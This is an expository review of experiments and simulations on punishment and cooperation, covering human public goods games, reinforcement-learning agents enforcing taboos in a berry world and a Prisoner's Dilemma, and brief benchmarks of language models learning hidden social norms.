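The effect of punishment also depends on how contributions determine what the group receives. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. Antisocial punishment again harmed cooperation in the standard game. But when the smallest contribution determined what the whole group received, punishment raised contributions substantially, people punished less, and the groups earned more.

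### Motives for punishing a contributor

Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge the most likely motive for punishing contributors in most cities. Punished free riders did not know who had punished them, but the high contributors were the obvious suspects. Players who had received more punishment in one round punished contributors more in the next. This effect was strong in seven cities, weaker in two and statistically unclear in the rest. Where it occurs, punishing free riders leads them to punish contributors, so a group that punishes free riders more often may also punish its contributors more often.

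Some players may punish cooperators to get ahead of them. Spending one token to remove three from a rival improves the punisher's relative position by two. If this were the only motive, antisocial punishment would vanish once it cost the punisher as much as it cost the target. Sylwester and colleagues review experiments that tested this by varying the cost of punishing. Among Swiss participants, antisocial punishment disappeared at equal cost. Among Dutch speakers, it made up 28% of all punishment when punishing cost less than it took away, about 20% at equal cost, and 13% when punishing cost three times as much as it took away. A wish to get ahead can explain why the share fell, but not why some players still punished when doing so worsened their relative position.

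People may also punish generous group members because they make others look bad. This would matter most when someone is choosing a partner from the group, and *Why hate the good guy?* (Pleasant and Barclay, 2018) tested that case. Groups of four played five rounds of a public goods game in which contributions were doubled and shared equally, and anyone could anonymously pay $1 to take $3 from another player. In half the groups, a fifth person watched and picked one of the four for a second game in which the chosen player could earn extra money.

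Without an observer, people mostly punished low contributors, and contributions increased from round to round. With an observer, antisocial punishment was much more common and contributions did not increase. Pleasant and Barclay ruled out differences in contributions, confusion about the rules and the amount of ordinary punishment as explanations. They interpret this to mean that a low contributor can compete either by giving more or by pushing the best contributor to give less.

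Reputation thus had the opposite effect from the one in Hilbe and Traulsen's model, where agents knew who had punished cooperators. In the experiment, contributions were public but punishers were anonymous, so the observer could reward generous people but could not avoid those who punished them. The Association for Psychological Science's *"You're Making Us Look Bad!"* reports Pleasant and Barclay's view that people outside the laboratory probably attack generous colleagues in subtle or indirect ways, because doing so openly looks bad.

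Some punishment in the antisocial category may not be hostile. A player who gave 5 tokens and punishes another who gave 5 may want both to give more. In most cities, the more a player had given, the less punishment they received from players who had given the same amount or less, as one would expect if some punishers were trying to raise contributions.

### Retaliation

Herrmann's students could only guess whom to retaliate against. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage after contribution and punishment in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish those players back. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

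*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), an earlier version of the study, reports on groups whose members changed every round. Players punished someone on 136 of 1,080 possible occasions, and their targets retaliated a quarter of the time, usually with at least as much force. Compared with a game without punishment, average contributions rose by less than three tokens in two sessions and fell in a third session, where four of the 12 players never contributed anything. The sessions were small, but it is fairly clear that the prospect of retaliation adds to the cost of punishing for cooperators who might otherwise have enforced the norm.

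Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, found that people who punished more often earned less. They had 104 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. Each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another, so most pairs played only a few. Players could cooperate by paying 1 to give the other 2 or 3, depending on the version, defect by taking 1 from the other, or punish by paying 1 to make the other lose 4. Adding the option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of choices when the benefit was 2 and from 43% to 60% when it was 3, but average earnings did not change significantly in either version. When the benefit was 2, the five highest earners never punished.

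The payoffs help to explain why. When cooperating gives the partner 3, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4. If the cooperator also defects in the next round, both earn 0, which is 4 less than the offender earned the round before. Punishing instead would leave the offender with −3, but the punisher would end up with −2 rather than 0. The highest earners generally answered defection with defection, which was a milder penalty and lost them less.

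Withholding cooperation is much less useful in a group of four. A player who stops contributing harms the two other contributors along with the free rider, and they may respond by contributing less themselves. The finding that winners don't punish therefore applies most clearly to pairs, where withholding cooperation affects only the offender.

### Longer games

Simon Gächter, one of the researchers behind the 16-city experiment, suspected that most experiments had ended too soon for the benefits of punishment to appear. He published a reply with Elke Renner and Martin Sefton in December 2008, summarized in the University of Nottingham's *The benefits of punishment* (2008). Groups with fixed members played for 50 rounds, and those that could punish contributed more and earned considerably more than those that could not. After a while, they hardly needed to punish. In Bryner's *Threat of Punishment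 Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter explains that the threat is enough because free riders "now know there are punishers out there". National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that at the very end, some players tried free riding and others punished without consequences.

The players in this experiment could punish once per round, anonymously, and had no good way to strike back. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether the long-run benefit of punishment depended on those limits. The study ran three versions for 30 rounds each, with ten groups per version: no punishment, one anonymous chance to punish per round, and unlimited punishment by players with permanent identification numbers. In the unlimited version, each round continued as long as anyone was willing and able to punish, so players could retaliate, punish those who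 retaliated, and carry on a feud in later rounds.

| | Average contribution, all 30 rounds | Average earnings, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.2 | 22.7 |
| One anonymous opportunity | 13.5 | 27.7 |
| Unlimited punishment | 12.6 | 24.3 |

Engelmann and Nikiforakis reproduced the long-run gain in earnings when people had one anonymous opportunity to punish per round. When punishment was unlimited, people contributed nearly as much, but some of them feuded, and spending on punishment did not decline. Their earnings were not significantly different from those of groups without punishment. However, each version had only ten groups, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gain, and earnings did not differ significantly between the two punishment versions either. Still, a group can keep contributions high for 30 rounds and lose most of the benefit to feuding.

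Most of the older studies that found a benefit from punishment prevented retaliation, either by shuffling the groups or by hiding who had punished whom. The review *Punishment: one tool, many uses* makes this point and cites a meta-analysis of 18 societies that found signs of publication bias towards positive results.

### When punishment leaves a group better off

By 2026, researchers had written more than 2,500 papers on punishment in public goods games, most of them varying one or two features at a time. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025; published in *Science* in April 2026), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues varied 14 at once, including group size (2 to 20), number of rounds (1 to 30), the return on contributions, the price of punishment and whether players could chat. The 7,100 participants made 147,618 decisions across 360 experimental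 conditions, which came in matched pairs that differed only in whether players could punish.

The first wave tested 320 conditions about once each. The second tested 40 new ones with 8 to 12 groups each, to check whether the patterns held. Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of players' endowments in the first wave and from 74% to 82% in the second.

Alsobay and colleagues measured welfare by what they call normalized efficiency:

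(group earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everybody contributes − earnings if nobody contributes).

The value is 0 for a group of complete free riders and 1 for a group of full contributors, and punishment can push it below 0. On average, the option to punish lowered it from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second. The second drop was borderline statistically significant.

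In a group that neither punishes nor rewards, efficiency equals the share of tokens contributed. The extra contributions in the first wave should therefore have raised efficiency by about 0.07. It fell by 0.08 instead, so punishment must have lowered it by roughly 0.15, about twice the gain from the extra contributions. In the second wave, the loss was about one and a half times the gain. These figures are rough because some groups could also reward each other, but they suggest that punishment in a typical game was excessive.

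The effect varied widely around these averages. In the first wave, it ranged from a 44% loss in efficiency (from 0.78 to 0.44) to a 43% gain (from 0.56 to 0.80). In the second, it ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain. The true range is probably narrower, because the most extreme results in any set of small experiments are partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between the games account for only about a third of the variation in the effects they measured.

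To find out what separated the good cases from the bad, Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict efficiency in the second. The model explained 53% of the variation, compared with 2% for the average forecast of 53 experts and 5% for that of 500 laypeople. No individual forecaster did better than the model. The researchers then scrambled one feature at a time and recorded how much the model's error grew.

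Scrambling the data on whether players could communicate increased the error by 60%, more than three times the increase from scrambling any other feature. Punishment consistently did more good, or less harm, when players could chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and whom to punish, which would reduce arbitrary and retaliatory punishment. Andrighetto and colleagues similarly found that groups that could communicate contributed and earned more, whether or not players could retaliate against their punishers.

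The next most important feature, at 18%, was whether players started with their tokens in their own account and chose how much to contribute, or started with them in the common pot and chose how much to withdraw. Starting with the tokens in the pot made punishment more beneficial if players could withdraw any amount, but less beneficial if they had to withdraw everything or nothing. Letting players see each other's earnings reduced the benefit when they could withdraw any amount and increased the harm when they had to withdraw everything or nothing.

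Whether contributions had to be all-or-nothing ranked third, and the number of rounds ranked fourth, at 11.5%. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could communicate, and less so when they could see each other's earnings. This qualifies Gächter's argument for patience, but it is hard to reconcile with the 50-round and 30-round experiments, in which punishment eventually became beneficial, apparently without any chat. Both experiments used small groups, with three players in the 50-round one and four in the 30-round one, and each token spent on punishment cost the punished player three. The model averages over many other games, some with as many as 20 players, and time alone may be enough to make punishment beneficial in small groups that cannot feud.

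Being able to reward others and a higher return on contributions also made punishment more beneficial, although neither improved the predictions much. The effectiveness of punishment, meaning how much it takes from the target per token spent, hardly mattered. This is surprising because a larger penalty should deter more. Alsobay and colleagues think that the setting may matter more than the penalty, or that their model failed to capture the penalty's effect. It is also possible that a harsher penalty deters more but destroys more each time someone uses it, and that these effects cancel out.

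The participants came from two online platforms, so the study cannot show how these features would combine with the population differences that Herrmann and colleagues found. Abdullah Almaatouq, who helped lead the study, warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that there is "a large gap" between such games and real policy problems.

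### Punishing for its own sake

Many participants in these experiments paid to punish people they would never meet again. In *The neural basis of altruistic punishment* (2004), Dominique de Quervain and colleagues looked for an explanation in the brain, using a game in which one player could entrust money to another. According to HealthDay's *Sweet Revenge May be a Hard-Wired Reward*, the second player then received $40, for a total of $50, and could share it or keep it all. A player whose trust had been abused could punish the other, only symbolically in some rounds and by reducing the offender's earnings in others.

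A PET scanner, which tracks blood flow, recorded the brain activity of about fifteen men while they learned of the betrayal and decided what to do. Punishment that hurt the offender activated the dorsal striatum more than symbolic punishment did. This region, which includes the caudate nucleus, is active when people pursue rewards. Men with stronger activity there were willing to spend more on punishing.

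At best, this evidence suggests that people expect satisfaction from punishing and pay for it as they would for anything else they enjoy. The sample was tiny, and the striatum is also involved in learning and planning actions, so activity there does not prove enjoyment. The men were also punishing someone who had wronged them personally, so the result is weak evidence about bystanders.

If people punish to change the offender's behaviour, they should punish less when the offender cannot learn from it. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* (Fudenberg and Pathak, 2010) tested this with 132 students, who played a public goods game in groups of four that changed every round. Some students learned after each round how much they had been punished, while others found out only after ten rounds. The delay should have discouraged anyone who was punishing to improve behaviour in the next few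 rounds, whether for their own benefit or that of the offender's future partners.

A larger share of players punished when the targets weren't told about it until later, and the total amount of punishment was about the same. Fudenberg and Pathak conclude that people have a stable preference for punishing those who contribute too little. Because the targets did eventually find out, some players may still have wanted to teach them a lesson, but they would have had to accept a long delay.

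The students who received no news of punishment contributed 60–65% of their tokens, compared with 35–45% for the others. With only six sessions, the size of that difference may be partly due to chance. But these students contributed without having experienced or seen any punishment, so they seem to have anticipated it. A simple Q-learner could not do this, because it lowers its estimate of the value of free riding only after being fined.

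Someone who enjoys punishing will do it even when they would gain more from second-order free riding. The threat of punishment can therefore persist through long periods without offenses, as in the 50-round game, and outlast an offender's resistance, as in the model of an inborn taste for punishing thieves.

Adding an outside reward can weaken this motive. In four experiments with 1,495 American adults, *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment* found that offering people a bonus for punishing unfair behaviour towards a third party cut their willingness to do it by nearly half. Participants also thought worse of punishers who accepted money. A large enough payment restored the willingness to punish, as did telling people that paid punishment would still look moral. A small bonus can therefore make people less willing to punish, apparently because it makes punishing look less moral,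 whereas any bonus makes punishing more attractive to an agent that simply adds up its rewards.

*Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026) reports psychological evidence that the urge to punish is only imperfectly suited to deterrence. Fudenberg and Pathak's students kept paying to punish people who could not respond for several rounds, and the low earners in Dreber's experiment kept answering defection with punishment when defecting in return would have cost them less. A free rider who has just lost tokens to an anonymous punisher can find revenge as satisfying as cooperators find punishing free riders, and will probably punish whoever contributed most.

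## The poisonous-berry experiment: learning to punish before learning to comply

In the models and laboratory games described so far, a player punishes simply by choosing to, which lowers the target's payoff. An agent that moves around in a simulated world has to learn to notice that someone has broken a rule, get within range and take aim, and at first it does not know that this will bring a reward. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, followed this process in agents that start out acting at random and eventually both enforce a rule and obey it.

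### A world with one bad berry

Twelve agents train together, each with its own neural network. In each episode, eight of them spend 1,000 steps in a small two-dimensional world, where they can move, turn and fire a "punishing beam" at a nearby agent. They see only the coloured squares around them, without being told what a berry or a rule is.

The world contains berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, and berries grow back so fast that the agents hardly compete for them. One colour is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every berry it eats earns it 1 point instead of 4. Agents cannot see whether they or others are poisoned.

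The poison is well worth avoiding, even though the learning algorithm discounts rewards by 1% per step, so that a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 points now. An agent that eats a berry every ten steps would lose about 11 discounted points to the poison, but gain only 4 from the berry. Tracing the loss to its cause is hard because the agent has eaten many other berries by the time its income drops. The algorithm also learns from sequences of 100 steps, so the poisonous berry and its first effect never appear in the same sequence, which probably makes the connection even harder to learn.

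Köster and colleagues compared three versions of this world: one without rules, one with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and one with a second taboo on a harmless berry. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of colour that the other agents can see but it cannot. The mark disappears when another agent punishes the marked one. Köster and colleagues compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could declare acts unlawful but ordinary citizens had to enforce the law and could take an outlaw's property.

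### What the payoffs imply

An agent that hits another with the beam loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the punisher receives those 35 points.

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked (just punishment) | +15 | 35 | −20 |
| Unmarked (unjust punishment) | −20 | 35 | −55 |

With a cost of 20 points and a bonus of 35, an agent that recognizes the mark gains 15 points for each offender it hits. An agent that cannot recognize the mark gains on average only if more than 20/35, or about 57%, of its targets are marked. This is the break-even share *c*/*b* from the introduction.

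Punishing also takes time. Fifteen points is slightly less than the value of four berries, so chasing an offender is worthwhile only if it takes less time than finding that many. A poisoned agent gets only 1 point per berry, so for it the same chase is worth fifteen berries. Punishing is therefore most attractive while poisoning is still common.

An agent gains at most 4 points from eating a taboo berry and loses 35 if punished. By the deterrence condition, eating the berry is a mistake if it raises the probability of punishment by more than 4/35, or about 11 percentage points. The true threshold is lower because there is usually another berry nearby to eat instead.

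Every punishment directly reduces the group's total points. A poisoned agent loses 3 points per berry, so a just punishment must prevent that loss on at least seven berries for the group to gain, and an unjust one on at least 19. The taboo can benefit the group only if agents learn to obey it and punishment becomes less frequent.

### The order of learning

Punishing an unmarked agent loses the punisher 20 points and earns nothing, and the agents learned to avoid this first. Group returns rose quickly as a result. Agents learned not to punish unmarked agents fastest in the world without rules, where punishing never earned a reward.

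Punishment of marked agents, by contrast, increased as agents became better at finding and hitting them, and later declined. Agents were eating fewer taboo berries by then, so the decline probably happened because there were fewer offenders to punish, not because enforcement was getting worse.

Compliance probably could not have come first. While agents fire at random, eating a taboo berry does not make punishment more likely. Once they stop hitting unmarked agents but are still bad at catching marked ones, they rarely punish anyone. Eating a taboo berry becomes a clear mistake only when punishers catch offenders reliably, and quickly enough for the learning algorithm to connect the penalty with the berry.

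Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo, they soon spent less time poisoned. After the initial learning period, they also earned more as a group than agents without rules, even counting the losses from punishment. Since the worlds differed only in their rules, this is strong evidence that the taboo caused the improvement.

To test whether early enforcement led to later compliance, Köster and colleagues compared 15 separately trained populations in each of the two worlds with taboos. They measured how much agents punished in the first 200 million training steps and how much time they spent poisoned in the next 200 million. With one taboo, populations that punished more early on tended to spend less time poisoned later (*r* = −0.79, *p* = 0.0004). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant (*r* = −0.39, *p* = 0.15). An earlier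 draft, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), gave the second correlation as −0.50. The draft suggests that this correlation may be weaker because populations with two taboos all punished a lot, so the amount of punishment varied little between them.

These correlations could have another explanation. For example, a population that learns quickly to see and steer would become good at both punishing and avoiding poison. Köster and colleagues therefore also tested agents individually. They copied agents at 20 points in training and put each copy in an otherwise empty room with either a berry or a marked agent. The copy had 30 steps to eat the berry or punish the agent, and it did not learn during the test.

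Agents trained with a taboo avoided the poisonous berry in this room, although nobody was there to punish them. They had evidently learned to avoid the berry itself, not just to behave well near potential punishers. Early readiness to punish was again correlated with later avoidance of the poison, strongly with one taboo (*r* = −0.86) and less clearly with two (*r* = −0.46, *p* = 0.085). The tests rule out that agents were responding to what others around them were doing at the time, but they can't rule out a general difference in learning speed, because the populations had already developed differently before the tests.

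### Why a pointless taboo helped

The second taboo protected nobody, and each punishment for breaking it reduced the group's score by 20 points. Yet agents trained with both taboos learned to avoid the poisonous berry faster and more thoroughly than agents trained with one. They ate more taboo berries and punished each other more at first, but later ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though twice as many colours were taboo.

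Köster and colleagues' explanation is that enforcement skills transfer between taboos. Chasing and hitting a marked agent is the same task whichever berry it ate, but agents must learn to avoid each berry separately. Making a harmless berry taboo gives agents more offenders to practise punishing, and better enforcement then makes it easier to learn to avoid the poisonous berry.

The payoffs suggest a second reason. Suppose that all 24 colours are equally common and that an agent has eaten ten berries at random without being caught. The probability that it is marked is 1 − (23/24)¹⁰, or 35%, with one taboo, and 1 − (22/24)¹⁰, or 58%, with two. A punisher that cannot yet recognize the mark would lose about 8 points per hit with one taboo and roughly break even with two. With one taboo, beginners therefore have more reason to stop punishing altogether before they have learned whom to punish.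 The drawback of a second taboo should be more unjust punishment early on. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) did observe this in an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*.

The second taboo raised group returns only in the middle of training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods, groups with two taboos earned significantly more than groups with one in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the difference in the sixth was not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The 2020 version suggests two reasons why less poisoning did not always mean higher earnings. Maintaining a useless rule reduces earnings, and agents may have avoided poison partly by moving more slowly, which also means collecting fewer good berries.

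In the 2020 version, the second taboo tended to help more when there were more agents, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect. This fits the explanation, since more agents means more offenders to practise punishing, and the other two changes make the poison harder to identify without help. But the benefit did not rise steadily with any of the three, and each combination of setting and rule had only about seven populations, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

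### Pointless rules as a source of information

The idea that pointless rules can be useful came from an earlier simulation with a different mechanism. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "silly" if obeying it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, as with many dress codes. Their agents already know every rule and don't need to learn how to punish, but they don't know how many members of their group are willing to punish.

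In each interaction, a potential offender obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. Under an important rule, the potential victim gains 1 if the offender obeys and loses 1 if not. Leaving the group yields 0, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Under a silly rule, the potential victim neither gains nor loses, but still finds out whether the bystander was a punisher. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction to signal that they are willing to punish.

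This information matters more when an agent is less sure of its estimate. If an agent believes that 60% of members are punishers, and is as confident as if it had met 50 members, meeting one non-punisher lowers its estimate to 59%. If it is only as confident as if it had met two, its estimate falls to 40%, and it may leave a good group. When nine interactions in ten concern silly rules, an agent can observe ten bystanders for every one whose behaviour affects its payoff.

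Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents. When 60% of members were punishers but agents were unsure of this, about three quarters of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilizing. When only 40% were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members because staying meant losing points. These benefits appeared only when agents lost few points by signalling. When agents were already confident that the group was good, they learned almost nothing new from silly rules, and the points lost to signalling made groups more likely to shrink and collapse.

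In both studies, a pointless rule helps while agents are still learning about enforcement, but afterwards it is mostly a drawback. Neither study shows that human societies have such rules for this reason. Köster and colleagues point out that an evolutionary explanation would also have to show that individuals who ignore silly rules do no better than those who follow them.

### Language models as newcomers

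Researchers now also use pointless rules to test whether language models can learn a norm from how others enforce it. Because the rules are arbitrary, a model cannot have just picked them up from its training text. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated cafés, shops and other settings where the other agents followed a hidden rule, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. Whenever an agent broke the rule, a red X appeared on it for everyone to see. After 200 steps of learning, the model had to complete new tasks without ever breaking the rule.

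The best model managed this in 55.3% of test episodes. The models tested, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned but learned little from seeing others sanctioned. Köster's agents also learned from their own rewards and penalties, but they had hundreds of millions of steps to make mistakes. A newcomer with 200 steps would benefit much more from watching other agents' mistakes, which don't reduce its own reward.

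*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness. A newcomer joined a group debate in which the others shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden writing rule, such as replacing "because" with an invented word. When the group also had habits that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied those too. The better it followed the hidden rule, the more of these habits it copied, even when copying them carried a penalty.

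Neither experiment lets the newcomer punish anyone, so neither tests whether practice in enforcing one rule helps with another. But an agent that mistakes a habit for a rule could easily punish others unjustly if it were able to, since it would treat departures from the habit as offences.

### A rule that rewards its enforcers

The poisonous-berry world is not a social dilemma, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it and there are plenty of berries for everyone. An agent that obeys the first taboo acts in its own long-term interest, and punishment mainly helps it by replacing a distant loss with an immediate one. The second taboo is better evidence that punishment alone can change behaviour, because agents learned to give up a berry that was good for them. A similar taboo on a more valuable food might do real harm, and agents would still be rewarded for enforcing it. Boyd and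 Richerson's point that punishment can stabilize almost any behaviour therefore applies to these learners too.

The environment determines which berries are taboo, marks every offender without error and rewards agents for punishing offenders. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that this reward was "exogenously determined and hefty". Without it, a punisher would lose 20 points and gain nothing, since another agent's poisoning does not affect it. Even the foresighted learners described earlier would then have no reason to punish. With the reward, there is no second-order free-rider problem, because an agent that leaves punishment to others forgoes 15 points. Dasgupta and Musolesi later drew on this experiment in their study of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

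Köster and colleagues suggest two ways such a reward might arise among people, neither of which the simulation includes. If groups punish those who fail to punish, even a slight tendency to conform could make punishing worthwhile. Victims might also reward those who help them retaliate.

The payoffs also remove the main motives people have for antisocial punishment. An agent that takes revenge on an unmarked punisher only loses another 20 points, and agents gain nothing from earning more than others. Unjust punishment here is mostly a mistake that agents make early in learning, so its disappearance does not show that learning would also eliminate revenge or rivalry. Köster and colleagues suggest that the high penalty for hitting an unmarked agent could represent the disapproval people might face for punishing the innocent, but they do not model that disapproval.

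It is also unclear whether enforcement would last once violations became rare. It could drift away, as vengefulness did in Axelrod's game, since an agent that forgets how to punish loses nothing until it meets an offender. A direct test would be to train a compliant population for a long time with almost no violations, then introduce agents that eat taboo berries. Köster and colleagues did not run such a test. The avoidance they observed in the empty room does not answer the question either, because agents could not learn there and so could not discover that the taboo was no longer enforced.

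In the 2020 version, some populations with a single taboo learned to punish only marked agents but later went back to punishing unmarked ones frequently. This did not happen in populations with two taboos. A lack of offenders to practise punishing could explain the difference, but Köster and colleagues did not establish the cause. They note that such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks.

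## Punishment by victims and by bystanders in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested learners similar to those in the berry experiment, but in a true social dilemma. The final version of their study, published in 2025, compares punishment by victims with punishment by bystanders and lets agents choose their partners.

### The simulation

Five agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, for which Dasgupta and Musolesi set the following payoffs.

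| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A defects** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

An agent earns 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partner does. Each defection lowers the pair's combined payoff by 2 points, from 6 when both cooperate to 4 when one defects and 2 when both defect.

Training lasts 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. At the start of an episode, every agent gets a partner, either at random or by choosing one. The chosen agent cannot refuse, so a popular agent may play with several partners in the same episode. In direct punishment, the two players decide after each game whether to punish each other. In third-party punishment, the program randomly picks two agents from outside the game, and each decides whether to punish one player.

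Each agent has up to three deep Q-networks (neural networks that take the place of a Q-table), one for choosing partners, one for playing and one for punishing. The punishing network receives the two players' latest moves, so it always has the information it needs to tell a cooperator from a defector. Neither it nor the playing network receives information about earlier punishments, so an agent can't take revenge on a particular punisher or change its next move because of a fine. Fines affect its behaviour only gradually, through training.

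Agents also have public reputations. Cooperating adds 1 to an agent's reputation and defecting subtracts 1. Punishing a defector adds 2, while punishing a cooperator subtracts 3. Being punished doesn't change an agent's reputation. The scores are always accurate and accumulate throughout training.

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested direct punishment, third-party punishment and both together, each with and without partner selection. They ran each of the six combinations 20 times. Populations of up to 30 agents behaved much like populations of five.

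### A loss of 3 or a profit of 2

An agent that punishes loses 10 points, and its target loses 3. If the target defected, the punisher also receives a bonus of 7 points in one version of the simulation and 12 in the other.

| Punishment | Punisher | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of a defector, with a bonus of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Of a defector, with a bonus of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Of a cooperator, in either version | −10 | −3 | −13 |

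With a fine of 3 and a gain from defecting of 1, cooperating is worthwhile if agents punish defectors at least 33 percentage points more often than cooperators. With the smaller bonus, an agent that punished indiscriminately would lose points on average even if everyone else defected. With the larger bonus, it would gain points only if more than 10/12 (about 83%) of its targets were defectors. The threshold in the berry experiment was 57%, so indiscriminate punishment is riskier here.

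Unjust punishment is also much worse for the group than just punishment. With the larger bonus, a just punishment reduces the group's total by 1 point, so the group gains overall if two such punishments lead to more than one extra act of cooperation. An unjust punishment cancels the benefit of six and a half acts of cooperation.

With a bonus of 7, agents in all six combinations learned not to punish, and every population ended up defecting. Dasgupta and Musolesi had included partner selection partly to see whether it could make up for the punisher's loss, since a just punisher gains reputation and agents with good reputations might attract better partners. The payoffs they chose make this unlikely. A just punishment raises an agent's reputation by 2 but loses it a net 3 points, while cooperating instead of defecting makes the same difference to its reputation and loses it only 1 point. An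 agent could therefore lose fewer points for the same gain in reputation by cooperating and leaving punishment to others, which is second-order free riding.

In these failed populations, the share of punishments that fell on defectors eventually reached 100%, but only because no cooperators were left to punish. A high share of just punishment is therefore not evidence that punishment is working.

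With a bonus of 12, all six combinations reached high levels of cooperation. If victims punish every defection, a cooperator facing a defector earns nothing from the game and 2 from punishing, while the defector earns 4 and loses 3. Two defectors who punish each other end up with nothing. Cooperating then earns 2 points more than defecting, whatever the partner does. The remaining results come from this version.

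### Direct punishment over 2,000 episodes

For more than a hundred episodes, victims punished frequently and often punished the wrong agents. Until about episode 185, populations with direct punishment had the lowest share of just punishment of any combination. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe this as normative pressure against cooperation. Defection stayed high, and the group's total reward fell.

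The large number of defectors also gave agents many chances to learn whom to punish. Agents began to punish justly more often at about episode 140, and by about episode 265 they punished only defectors. Cooperation began to rise sharply only at about episode 350. Dasgupta and Musolesi averaged their figures over 100 episodes, so these episode numbers are approximate, but as in the berry experiment, agents learned to enforce the rule before they learned to obey it.

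Punishment then became rare. By about episode 475, populations with direct punishment punished less than any others, because they had few defectors and had learned not to punish cooperators. But cooperation levelled off before it was complete, and with partner selection, roughly 10% of the population kept defecting.

### The remaining defectors

Dasgupta and Musolesi attribute this plateau to the decline in punishment. As defectors became rare, so did profitable opportunities to punish, which reduced the pressure on the remaining defectors to change.

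This explanation is incomplete. A defector's incentive depends on how likely its own defection is to be punished, and that probability need not fall when other agents stop defecting. If victims punished every defection, the last defector would still lose 3 points to gain 1. Once cooperators are safe from punishment, defecting remains profitable only if victims leave more than two thirds of defections unpunished. We cannot tell whether they did from the share of punishments that were just, because that share leaves out unpunished defections.

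Uneven enforcement is one possible cause. Suppose that two of the five agents punish defectors and the other three never punish. With random partners, each of the three meets a punisher half the time, which is often enough to make cooperating the better choice. Each punisher meets the other punisher only a quarter of the time, so it would gain by defecting, even though it punishes others for doing so.

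Alternatively, some agents may have kept defecting because their estimates of what cooperating earns were out of date. Consider an agent that last tried cooperating when its partners were defecting and punishing half of all cooperators. Cooperating then earned it −1.5 points on average. Its partners now cooperate and punish every defection, so defecting earns it 4 − 3, or 1 point. Cooperating would now earn it 3, but the agent keeps defecting because it still values cooperating at −1.5. By the end of its exploration schedule, it tries the move it values less in only 0.5% of games, so with about 20 games per episode, it would test cooperation about once every ten episodes.

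The published results are consistent with both possibilities. Telling them apart would require knowing how often each agent defected and how many of its defections went unpunished. In a population of five, the 10% figure could come from one persistent defector in half the runs or from occasional defection by everyone.

Without partner selection, cooperation also fluctuated slightly after about episode 750, and punishment moved in the opposite direction. Dasgupta and Musolesi interpret this as a cycle in which agents start to free ride when cooperation is high and others then punish them. The inspection game produces similar cycles because its inspectors lose money when crime is rare. That explanation doesn't apply to Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents, which earn 2 points from every defector they punish, however few there are.

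Agents can punish less often without becoming less willing to punish. The simulation provides little evidence of whether their willingness would also decline over a longer period. Deep Q-networks train repeatedly on stored experiences, and the punishing network can store up to 524,288 of them. When only one kind of punishment is available, an agent makes about 20 punishment decisions per episode, or 40,000 over the whole run. If the network stores each decision once, it never discards its early experience of profiting from defectors. An agent with a shorter memory might forget how to respond to defection after a long period without any.

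### Third-party punishment

Until about episode 210, populations with punishment by bystanders (third-party punishment) had the highest share of just punishment. This gave agents a reason to cooperate early on, and cooperation rose quickly to a higher level than with direct punishment.

Early on, the share of just punishment was lowest where defection was most common. This is surprising, because if agents punished at random, that share would equal the share of defectors. Bystanders must have been better than victims at picking out defectors, even though their punishing networks received the same kind of information. Dasgupta and Musolesi do not explain why. In the version with the bonus of 7, bystanders at first punished more unjustly than victims because their populations contained more cooperators, so third-party punishment does not always start out more just.

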